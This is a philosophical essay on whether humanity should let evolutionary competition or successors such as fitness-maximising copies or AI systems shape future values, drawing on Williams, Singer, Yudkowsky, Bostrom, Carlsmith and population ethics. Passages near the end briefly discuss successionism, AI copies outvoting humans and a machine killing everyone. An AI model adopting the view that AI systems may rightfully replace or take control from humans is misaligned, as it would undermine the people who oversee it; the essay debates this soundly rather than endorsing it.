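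In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that trying to make sure later generations share our values requires us not only to be confident in those values but also to believe that they are objective. He thought that belief misguided, so he advised against trying to fix the values of future societies, just as we refrain from judging past ones. This advice is attractive if later generations will work out their values for themselves. In an evolutionary future, however, competition would determine their values, and it is hard to see why someone confident enough to defend her values against a neighbour should let competition replace them.

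### Would their approval make it good?

Expressivists think that calling something wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral fact. Critics often assume that expressivists must therefore think cruelty would be fine if everybody approved of it. Simon Blackburn, in *Spreading the Word* (1984), replies that this is itself a moral claim, and a bad one. Someone who says that kicking dogs would be right if we felt differently is endorsing an attitude that lets human feelings settle how we may treat dogs. Blackburn thinks kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, and it would hurt them just as much if we all enjoyed watching.

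The reassuring reply about the fitness maximisers also depends on the moral claim that a society is good if its members approve of it. The visitor can reject this because she cares whether the members have friends and enjoy their lives. She can say that their approval wouldn't make their society good, and neither would hers if somebody edited her mind until she approved. She would say the same of the islanders whose water contained a drug that made them content.

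A copy can use the same form of words to say that our love of concerts doesn't make them worthwhile, and that they would still be a waste if every copy came to love them. Blackburn offers no neutral way to settle the dispute. If someone asks whether the visitor is *really* right, or only right by her own standards, he will say that this is another moral question, which she can answer only by thinking again about friendship, enjoyment and copies.

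Expressivism has more trouble explaining how the visitor could think that her deepest values might be mistaken. Blackburn answers that she is imagining improvements, such as more information or sympathy, that would lead her to give them up. In a 2007 article, Andy Egan objected that some of her values might survive every change she would count as an improvement. She would then have to conclude that those values can't be mistaken, while allowing that another person's equally stable values might be. A copy could reach the same conclusion about its love of fitness. The visitor can be a little more modest, because she doesn't know which of her values are that stable.

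### How much of our values would the future need?

Yudkowsky makes a much bolder judgement in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. Those values have many parts, and he thinks losing just one could make the future almost worthless. He compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

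His main example is boredom. Humans dislike doing the same thing over and over, even when it is the best thing they have found so far. An agent without this dislike would explore only as long as it expected exploring to improve its results. Suppose such an agent has 1,000 days of work ahead and tries ten ways of checking accounts for five days each. It would then use the best one for the remaining 950 days and have no reason to want a change. A mind that kept every human value except the dislike of repetition might fill the future with repeats of a single excellent experience.

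Hanson read the argument and disagreed. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that we are judging the path evolution took by the values it gave us, so naturally it looks lucky. He also thought an evolved alien species would probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well have something like boredom, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour.

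Given that estimate, "almost nothing of worth" seems too strong for some societies of fitness maximisers. A clan of cheerful clones would have pleasure, great skill and a deep knowledge of physics. A world of rival lineages might also produce enormous variety, as evolution has among insects, though no one there would value it. The visitor needs only the weaker claim that these worlds are much worse than one that also has friendship, music and jokes.

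Yudkowsky thinks "better" refers to the things humans value, such as happiness and freedom, and would still refer to them if someone altered our brains. On his view, we and the copies don't disagree about which world is better. The copies could understand which world is better in this sense and have no desire for it. We can therefore condemn their society without accusing them of a mistake, but this view would worry anyone who hoped that "better" meant more than "better by standards like ours".

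### Williams on the human prejudice

In *The Human Prejudice*, the best-known defence of judging as human beings, Williams argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important or unimportant. People sometimes feel that human life is absurd because the universe is so large. Williams thinks they assume human life has failed a test of cosmic significance, when no such test exists.

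The reply that our disapproval is "only" one point of view is confused in a similar way. "Only" suggests that our judgement lacks something a better judgement would have. But if there is no cosmic point of view, no judgement can be made from one, so ours isn't defective for lacking it.

Human beings can therefore matter more to us without mattering more to the universe. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we do all we can to rescue them before we know anything else about them. Singer calls this preference speciesism, because he thinks being human is no better a reason for it than being white or male. He would look instead at each individual's characteristics, such as self-awareness. Williams asks why those characteristics should matter. If they matter because we esteem them, then human beings can matter because we care about them. If they matter because the world is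 simply better for containing them, Singer's argument relies on the cosmic point of view again.

Utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it on impartially. Williams thinks they haven't imagined what this would be like. He says it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who both reply that this applies only to an observer who ignores happiness. Grau answers that even an observer who also felt all the happiness would find the suffering too much to bear, as Alyosha does in *The Brothers Karamazov* when he refuses to make mankind happy by torturing one child. This may be true of anyone who had to feel everything at once, but it doesn't show that the utilitarian's ranking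 is wrong, because we can compare two totals without feeling either.

Williams ends by imagining alien visitors. If they simply want to destroy us, we fight back, and we needn't debate their rights first. Harder cases involve aliens who mean well. Some might look revolting, with faces that seethe with what seem to be worms, and might want to live very close to us and make the world more disgusting by our standards. Others might look pleasant and be much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities.

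Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that Williams says we already have but seldom need to state, because no other species on Earth can argue with us. The collaborators would appeal to principles they share with the aliens. If the aliens concluded that this part of the universe would never improve until we were gone, the collaborators might have to agree, and they couldn't be sure that any hesitation wasn't just another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

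### Does this excuse any group's loyalty to itself?

Singer answered that the courageous thing is to ignore the tribal instinct to support our own race, country or species right or wrong, and to say "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and far-sighted judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but said that we should accept it if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu argued that racists could use race exactly as Williams uses humanity. He said that on Williams's account, anything could count as a reason, depending on what we happened to care about.

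Williams had tried to separate racism from our preference for humans. When racists have to justify themselves, they usually make false claims about intelligence or character, while people who say "it's a human being" don't normally offer anything further. Savulescu points out that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could drop the false claims and appeal to loyalty alone. Grau replies that Williams was describing how prejudices actually work, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that our preference isn't a prejudice.

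Savulescu is right that an appeal to loyalty can't by itself distinguish Williams's resisters from an honest racist. But Williams claims only that species loyalty is a coherent ethical idea. He says people can argue about its merits, and he mentions the lies and violence that often come with loyalty to a group. We can condemn the racist because he treats people cruelly and because they can tell him so, and neither reason requires a cosmic point of view. So we can accept Williams's argument and be loyal to our own species without having to respect every other loyalty.

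The argument does not refute Singer either. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that someone who denies that humans are more important is also judging from a human point of view. Singer starts from concern for suffering wherever it occurs, and on Williams's account he is as entitled to do so as the resisters are to start from loyalty. When he says he is on the side that does what is right, he too has chosen a side by his own values.

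The copies can be loyal to their line just as Williams's resisters are loyal to humanity. This matters less than it seems, because being loyal to one side doesn't require condemning the other. A football supporter can want her team to win without thinking the other team is bad. If species loyalty were our only ground for opposing the fitness maximisers, we would have reason to defend ourselves against them but no objection to a galaxy of them that never came near us.

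We can test whether our objection comes from loyalty to humans by separating humanity from the other things we care about. If the future had to belong either to aliens with tentacles who love their friends and play something like string quartets, or to beings with human bodies and genes who want only fitness, many of us would choose the aliens. Our complaint about fitness maximisers is then mainly about what is missing from their lives, and someone with no special loyalty to humans could share it.

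A defender of Williams might answer that the beings with human bodies aren't human in the sense that matters. Savulescu imagines that half the population turns out to be made of silicon. He expects we wouldn't much mind, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that Williams relies on the everyday idea of a human being, which already includes much of what we value about one another, and that our silicon neighbours would fit it. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reads it as making a similar point about the concept of a human being. In this sense, the fitness maximisers might not be human even if every one of them descended from us. But then loyalty to humanity is very close to loyalty to friendship, play and the rest, and the charge of tribalism no longer applies.

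### Might a more advanced civilisation know better?

The managerial aliens are wiser than we are, and the copies might be too. They would have had thousands of years longer to do science, and perhaps philosophy. Some people who aren't troubled by such futures say we have no authority to judge a civilisation far more advanced than our own. They add that we no longer have the values of people who lived 50,000 years ago, and we don't regret it.

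We would probably not regret a change in our values, whatever it was, because we would judge it by the values we ended up with. The meaning of "advanced" is also unclear. Suppose two civilisations have equally good technology and differ only in how much their members suffer. Someone who judges civilisations by their technology alone has no reason to prefer either, but hardly anyone is indifferent between them.

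Advanced beings have authority about facts. If the copies had a well-tested theory of consciousness, the visitor should believe them about whether the worker who checked accounts for three years felt anything, and this might overturn her judgement of its life. But their recommendations would also reflect what they want. Customers can learn a lot about engines from an honest car dealer, but they shouldn't let him decide how much they spend. A helpful adviser can also go wrong if it forgets whom it is advising. If we made one chimpanzee as clever as a human and asked it to improve life for the rest, it might recommend things that suit humans, such as health insurance and supermarkets.

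The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries that greatly enhanced people might have a higher moral status than ours and might be entitled to sacrifice us for their own ends. If they concluded that they were entitled to, and their moral knowledge were far better than ours, we would have good reason to agree and no ground for complaint. His solution is not to create them, since we have no duty to bring such needy beings into existence, and their needs never arise if we don't.

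Unless moral realism is true, it is hard to say what fitness maximisers could know about morality that we don't. They might be better than we are at working out what our values imply, in which case we should listen to them. Otherwise they just have different values. They could surpass us in every science without ever having asked what someone who loves music would want if she understood more.

### What would we value on reflection?

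That last question is about ideal reflection, or what an agent would value if it were fully informed, coherent and had time to think. Asking it lets the visitor admit that she may be wrong without deferring to the copies.

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, uses a definition of value from the philosopher David Lewis. Something is a value for you if you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. By this definition, you may have values that you can't yet appreciate. A chimpanzee can't understand human ambitions or philosophy, and we may be just as unable to imagine what greatly enhanced beings would care about. Bostrom argues that we can explore those ways of living without giving up our present values, because those values might already include some of what we found.

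The visitor can put the copies' values to this test one at a time. She might come to admire their patience, and how readily one of them gives up its machine to save a hundred. The work of checking accounts might, like mathematics, be absorbing to someone who understood it properly. She ought to find this out before she condemns anything. But her main objection is that the copies value nothing except fitness, and it is hard to think of a fact that would remove that objection, since she already knows what a copy is and that there will be many of them.

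Lewis's phrase "perfectly acquainted" is a problem here. To know what it is like to want only fitness, the visitor might have to become a fitness maximiser, and she would then want to remain one. That wouldn't show that she had valued fitness before the change. We need some way to tell learning about a value from acquiring a different one. We could ask which ways of changing her mind she would agree to beforehand. She would probably accept reading, argument and years of living among the copies, but she would refuse an edit that could have made her approve of anything.

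Yudkowsky predicts that people who are horrified by a strange but good future wouldn't stay horrified for long. He may well be right when the horror comes from unfamiliarity, as it often does. But horror could also fade because people got used to something dreadful, so we would have to know why it had faded.

The copies might reflect on their values too. Williams thought that idealising a person's reasoning removes false beliefs and poor deliberation but can't determine their ends. *A Humanistic Discipline* calls this our ethical freedom, and the copies would also have it. Like Street's coherent eccentrics, they could reflect for as long as they liked and still want only fitness.

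They might still change their minds about whose copies count. A copy that found its own standard arbitrary might begin to care about other lineages, or it might feel as a mother does when asked why she prefers her own child, but neither response would lead it to value music.

Human beings may not agree after reflection either. A few people defend ethical fitnessism and put the survival of their genes first, and we don't know that careful thought would lead them and the musicians to agree. "Our point of view" is many overlapping ones. The visitor can speak for the many people who care about friendship and enjoyment, but not for everyone.

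Agar offers a way to prefer human lives without claiming that they are better for everyone. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. He opposes radical enhancement because it would cut us off from ourselves, from the people we love and from experiences that matter to humans. His view allows us to refuse to become like the copies even if their way of life suits them perfectly, but it doesn't give us an objection to their living that way somewhere else.

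Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, argues that Agar's case is circular because being human doesn't require us to stay human. It is circular if Agar means that we should preserve human experiences because we happen to have them. Agar could avoid the circularity by saying that we value these experiences and would still value them on reflection, but his case would then depend more on that reflection than on our being human. Falao also objects that we have no clear definition of a human being, since someone full of implants might be genetically identical to the rest of us.

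Falao suggests that Agar could accept enhancement if it happened gradually over many generations, because its direction would be easier to control. For the values at issue here, gradual change might be more dangerous than sudden change. Suppose each generation cares 2% less than its parents about everything except reproduction. Parents would hardly notice the difference in their own children, but after 100 generations about 13% of the original concern for friends, music and play would be left, and after 200 less than 2%. Every generation could sincerely approve of the next, even though the first would be appalled by the last. If the first generation wants to object, it has to look ahead to the end of the sequence before it begins, because by then hardly anyone will care enough to object.

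## How should we choose between futures that each approve of themselves?

Looking ahead in this way means comparing futures that nobody lives in yet. Suppose that people alive now could bring about any of three worlds. The people of world E are eudaemonic agents, who love music and their friends. The people of world F want only fitness. World G contains both kinds, in separate regions, with a treaty between them. Here are some invented ratings of the three worlds out of ten:

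| | World E | World F | World G |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of E | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| People of F | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| People alive now | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The people of F approve of F as much as the people of E approve of E, so the fact that F's inhabitants would be satisfied doesn't help anyone choose between the two.

### Whose ratings count?

If we count only people alive now, E wins with 8. But this method leaves out the inhabitants of the chosen world, who may outnumber us by billions to one.

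Suppose we count only the ratings of people who would live in the world we choose. E and F then tie with 10 each from their own people, and the compromise, G, comes last with 7 from everybody in it. People who would have hated E or F don't lower its score, because they wouldn't exist if we chose it.

If we also count people who might have existed, and the two groups are equally large, E and F each get 10 + 1 = 11, but G, the compromise, gets 14 and now comes first. However, the groups probably wouldn't be equally large, since the people of F are very good at multiplying. If there were *n* of them for each person of E, F would get 10*n* + 1 and G would get 7(*n* + 1). F would then win whenever *n* was greater than 2, so this method would favour the fitness maximisers for being numerous.

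It is also unclear which possible people to include. For every possible person who prefers E to F, we can describe another who prefers F to E just as strongly, so if all of them count, their ratings cancel out. If we include only those who would live in one of the worlds on offer, the result can depend on which worlds are on offer. Suppose someone adds a fourth world, whose people would rate E at 9 and both F and G at 1. If the groups are the same size, E now beats G by 20 to 15, even if nobody intends to create the fourth world.

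### Can we put their values on one scale?

These sums assume that a 10 from the people of E means as much as a 10 from the people of F. We can give the numbers a meaning within each group by asking about gambles. If someone from E rates G at 7, she is indifferent between getting G for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of E and a one-third chance of F, because 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7. But if we multiply all the ratings from the people of F by ten, the new ratings describe the same preferences and choices between gambles. The totals for two groups of equal size are then 20 for E, 101 for F and 77 for G, so F wins.

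One remedy is to give every group the same range, with 10 for the best world it can imagine and 1 for the worst. But then worlds that nobody can reach affect the result. Suppose the people of F can imagine a world so full of copies that moving from E to F would take them only a tenth of the way there. They now rate E at 1, F at 1.9 and G at 1.6. E wins with a total of 11, against 8.6 for G and 2.9 for F. A being that always wants more copies may also have no best world to rate at 10.

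Some economists have concluded that such comparisons are meaningless. Others reply that we make them every day, for instance when a father judges which of his daughters would be more upset to miss a party. But his daughters have similar brains and show disappointment in similar ways. We would have much less evidence for comparing a musician's love of music with a copy's desire for more copies, especially if the copy felt almost nothing.

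### Nobody to complain

Instead of adding up ratings, we might ask whether either choice would wrong anybody. Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* why this is difficult when a choice affects who will exist. In one example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child, and because she is so young she gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child. As long as the first child's life is worth living, the child can't say that her decision made it worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

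It also applies to large policies, because they affect who meets whom and when people conceive their children. After a few centuries, two different policies would lead to entirely different populations. If we choose F, the copies exist and are glad of it, while the musicians never exist, which wrongs nobody. If we choose E, the same is true with the roles reversed. Only people who lived through the change would have a complaint on their own behalf.

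Even if each future would approve of itself, it may not be acceptable to choose either one. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life will be just worth living, and without the contract the couple would not have conceived it. Most of us think the couple did something wrong, even if the child never complains.

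Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle doesn't require a victim, so it explains why the girl had a reason to wait. But we can't use it to choose between E and F, because the number of people would be different, and which people would be better off depends on the theory of well-being.

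### Choices that change our values

People sometimes face a similar problem in their own lives. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers someone who will prefer to be single if they marry and prefer to be married if they stay single. He argues that you should compare how you would feel about marriage if you were married with how you would feel about single life if you were single, and ignore how you would feel about the life you didn't lead. If we treat the worlds the same way, we ignore the ratings of 1, and E and F tie at 10.

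Someone considering a career in the police might know that the job would make her value conformity more than she does now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that she evaluate each outcome by a weighted average of the values she has at different times, including her present ones.

Suppose we give the values of people alive now a weight of *w*, and give the rest to the people of the world we choose. The scores are

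*E: 8w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 2w*

*F: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w*

*G: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w*

E then beats F if our own values have any weight, and it beats G at every weight. But E's win over F depends on the inhabitants of E and F rating their own worlds equally. If the people of F rated it at 12, E would win only if *w* were above one quarter. A planner could always increase a world's score by making its people easier to please.

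The analogy between one person's life and a series of generations is also imperfect. A police officer has to live with what her younger self chose, and she may owe that younger self some loyalty. The copies are different people and made no promises to us. Giving our values extra weight in their world therefore needs a defence that doesn't rely on prudence.

### Lewis on the rule of one generation

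C. S. Lewis would have objected to anyone making the choice without believing in an objective moral law. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined a generation that could make its descendants want whatever it chose. He thought that what people might call humanity's conquest of nature would give a few hundred people power over billions, and that later generations would live under "the dead hand of the great planners and conditioners".

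Parents have always tried to pass on their values. Lewis accepted this if the parents believed that they and their children were subject to the same moral law, which he called the Tao. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son this, is like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If he teaches it only because brave sons are useful, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

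The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that even if planners would be tyrants without such a law, that wouldn't be evidence the law exists. He also thinks Lewis confuses creating someone with changing someone. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You divert it towards another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. You haven't broken into Alice's house while she slept and altered her brain, and Bob is glad to exist.

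Knowing what Bob would value doesn't make him less free, either. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because you would pursue your present goals, you could still leave your job and join the circus. Carlsmith doesn't think this answers every worry about influencing other people's values. Very young children, for example, have no settled values to respect, so parents can't help forming some of their children's values.

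His reply clears someone who chooses F as well as someone who chooses E, because the copies would be as free as Bob. It doesn't clear someone who edits existing musicians until they want only fitness. If we refused to choose and competition decided later generations' values instead, those generations would have no planners to blame, but they would have no more control over their values.

### Keeping what we already value

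The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose we could either add something worth 5 units without losing anything, or destroy something worth 5 and replace it with something worth 10. The total rises by 5 either way, so someone who cares only about the total would be indifferent. Cohen thought we have a reason to keep the existing thing, because we value that particular thing and not just the amount of value in it.

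Samuel Scheffler applies a similar idea to the distant future in *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018). Valuing something involves more than believing it is valuable. I might accept that your grandmother's rug is as fine as my own grandmother's, but only the loss of my grandmother's would upset me. He argues that this kind of attachment requires acquaintance, so we can't be attached in this way to things that have never existed. Our concern for later generations grows out of what we already love, because we want people to go on making music and forming friendships after we die.

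This is a reason to give extra weight to the preferences of people alive now. The philosopher Hilary Greaves complained in a review that Scheffler describes how future generations matter to us without showing why they should. Scheffler could reply that a parent doesn't need to justify her love for her children from a neutral standpoint before she saves for their education.

A greater difficulty is that attachment favours whatever already exists. Hunter-gatherers could have appealed to it to reject farming, and once F existed, its people could appeal to it to reject a plan to replace their clans with musicians. They would have the same kind of reason as we do now, just as two families can each have a reason to keep their own heirlooms. This reason can also be outweighed. Cohen and Scheffler don't say that we must keep everything we love whatever the consequences, and someone deeply attached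 to string quartets might still give them up to prevent great suffering.

### Sharing with people unlike us

Our own values might favour G over E. Carlsmith stresses that we value tolerance, helpfulness and the inclusion of those whose values differ from ours. If Alice already exists and makes paperclips in her own house from her own wire, most of us think we should leave her alone.

Groups that don't value tolerance may still gain by sharing. If the people of E and F fought for control with equal chances, each side would get (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 on average, so both would prefer G. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a similar example, in which animal welfarists want fewer wild animals to suffer and deep ecologists want to preserve nature's diversity. They might agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, such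 as insects that larger animals don't need. If each side considers this deal 60% as good as complete victory, each gets a certain 60 instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth 50 on average.

Sharing can require very little sacrifice if one side is easily satisfied. A reader of Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* suggested giving people with ordinary values everything within a billion light years, and people with vast impartial ambitions everything beyond that. Another reader thought we could reach about ten billion light years. The nearer region would then be only a thousandth of the total volume, but it would contain more galaxies than most people could want.

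Dividing territory doesn't help people who care about what happens everywhere, an objection raised in another comment on the post. Someone who hates factory farms won't feel compensated if another part of the universe is full of vegans. If the workers in F's region were in agony, however far away, a music lover who cared about suffering would not rate G at 7. The people of F also have a reason to reject the treaty if their chance of victory is above two thirds, because they would then do better by fighting. Long competition would have made them very good at winning.

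Tolerance applies most clearly to people who already exist. It may require us to share the world with Alice if she exists, but it doesn't require us to create her. We could therefore choose E over G without being intolerant, provided this didn't require forcibly stopping anyone alive from becoming a fitness maximiser.

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, argues for sharing control of the future with AI systems whose preferences differ from ours. He expects them to be conscious and to share many of our moral concepts, because they learn from human data. He would be happy to grant them some control, as he would human children. But children grow up slowly and form their values partly by living with us. If every mind had one vote, AI copies that doubled in number daily would soon outvote everyone else.

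### The dispute about whether the future should be human

People in the technology industry have already quarrelled over a similar choice. According to Business Insider, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. A website for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, has since said that its supporters have no affinity for biological humans.

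Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), says his answer depends on what replaces us. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly and make art we couldn't understand. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would want our successors to be conscious, to exist as separate individuals and to care about art and philosophy. The copies in F might be conscious and would probably be separate individuals, but they would study philosophy only if it helped them reproduce.

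Even if successors had all these qualities, Alexander would not let them kill us. He thinks we should defeat an advanced alien fleet coming to take the Earth if we could, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be more willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't use force. His argument from rights is therefore an objection only to bringing about F by force. It wouldn't apply if the last musicians happily chose to have no children and left everything to the copies.

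Panickssery objects even to peaceful replacement. She prefers her own kind much as she prefers her own family, and she wouldn't sterilise her relatives so that kinder and happier people could take their place. Her view resembles Williams's loyalty to humanity, but she would accept extremely gradual change if each generation endorsed the next. That condition wouldn't exclude F, because a population's love of music could decline by 2% a generation with everyone's approval.

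One reader answered that biology had also given him a desire to hurt people who opposed him, which he worked hard to suppress. Having a preference, even a deep one, doesn't settle whether we should act on it. But most people keep their preference for their own family when they think about it.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent reason to prefer a future of biological humans to one of intelligent AI systems. Human extinction would still be a disaster for everyone alive at the time, but those people are a tiny part of all who will ever live. Someone who gives present people special weight may therefore reject a replacement that the utilitarian would accept.

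### How rare are very good futures?

E might not be close to the best we could do. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value available to us. It separates our chance of surviving this century, which means avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, from the expected value of the future if we survive. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of the best possible value. The future's expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while doubling what survivors achieve would raise it to 16%.

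A future could lose most of its value through several modest failures. If its value is the product of ten factors, such as how happy people are and how well they use distant galaxies, getting each factor 80% right gives 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of the best result. If the factors add up, the same civilisation gets 80%. How many futures come close to the best one therefore depends a great deal on whether the factors multiply or add.

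Even if very few possible futures are very good, we might reach one by aiming for it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. They think the most likely route to a very good future is partial agreement about ethics, combined with trade or compromise between those who still disagree. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that we are very unlikely to reach such a future unless people try hard to.

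Nobody steers an evolutionary future, so it would realise our values only by luck. This is a strong reason to avoid such a future, whatever those values are. But a fitness maximiser could make the same argument. It might say that very few arrangements of matter contain nearly as many copies as possible, and that concert halls aren't among them. We still have to decide which values to promote.

Missing the best future also needn't be a tragedy. According to one comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value need not be barren. Our own world with all pain and harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Someone could therefore choose a modest version of E over a risky attempt at something far greater, particularly if she is attached to the people and music she already knows.

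### Could anyone enforce the choice?

Choosing E would achieve little if competition later turned it into F. Bostrom wants to make sure that eudaemonic agents always have somewhere to flourish. He doesn't propose to eliminate every non-eudaemonic agent, since many would be harmless and robots without feelings might make the eudaemonic agents richer. His tax on outsourcing mental work would cost less than a ban, because outsourcing would often be the most efficient way to do a job.

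Bostrom doubts that music lovers could protect their way of life with their own money, partly because more efficient rivals might influence governments to pass unfair laws. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might all want eudaemonic life to survive into the distant future and still not donate, because each knows that a single donation will hardly affect the outcome.

A very small tax could be enough. In the earlier calculation, one type multiplied by 1.02 each generation and the other by 1.01. If a government took 1% of the faster type's output each generation, that type's growth factor would fall to 1.0098, and the slower type would gradually gain on it. But a neighbouring country without the tax would keep growing by a factor of 1.02, and after 1,000 generations it would have grown about 20,000 times as much as the country with the tax. A country that foresaw this might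 give up its concerts for fear of being conquered, long before any conquest took place.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, secure against outside rivals and internal threats. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. To keep control over distant settlers, a singleton might give them a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to their offspring, which is close to what Lewis feared.

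Hanson's fear that a civilisation would decay if it stopped evolving applies to a singleton too. In *On Evolved Values*, he expects a singleton to cling to its old values while its influence declines, and he says this would work only until the singleton met aliens who had gone on evolving. He later added that there might be an equilibrium in which maximising reproduction also served other values. Bostrom's taxes would be meant to create something like that equilibrium, but Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for very long.

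A singleton could still change. Bostrom says it could allow experiments and intervene if they became dangerous. Assadi says a chosen future could still include competition that someone had set up for a purpose, such as businesses competing for customers and politicians for votes. Such competition might keep the economy inventive. It is less clear what would correct the singleton itself if it governed badly, because no rival could overtake it.

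The technologies that would help humanity choose its future could also help a tyrant keep power. Assadi mentions leaders who never die of old age, and AI systems that enforce laws and can be reset if their goals drift. He thinks losing humanity's potential through competition may be an existential risk, but that preventing it may be intractable or carry serious risks of its own. Choosing well would also require far more knowledge of long-run consequences than we have. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and leaves open whether anyone should promote one now.

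Suppose people alive now rate a permanent tyranny at −10. Without a singleton, they expect E or F with equal chances, which is worth (8 + 2)/2 = 5. With a singleton, they expect tyranny with probability *t* and otherwise E, which is worth 8 − 18*t*. The singleton is better only if *t* is below one sixth. If the chance of F without a singleton is only 10%, *t* must be below about 3%. Nobody can estimate either probability that precisely. This uncertainty favours safeguards that later people could undo, such as treaties that expire unless the parties renew them, as long as competition leaves time to replace them with something stronger.
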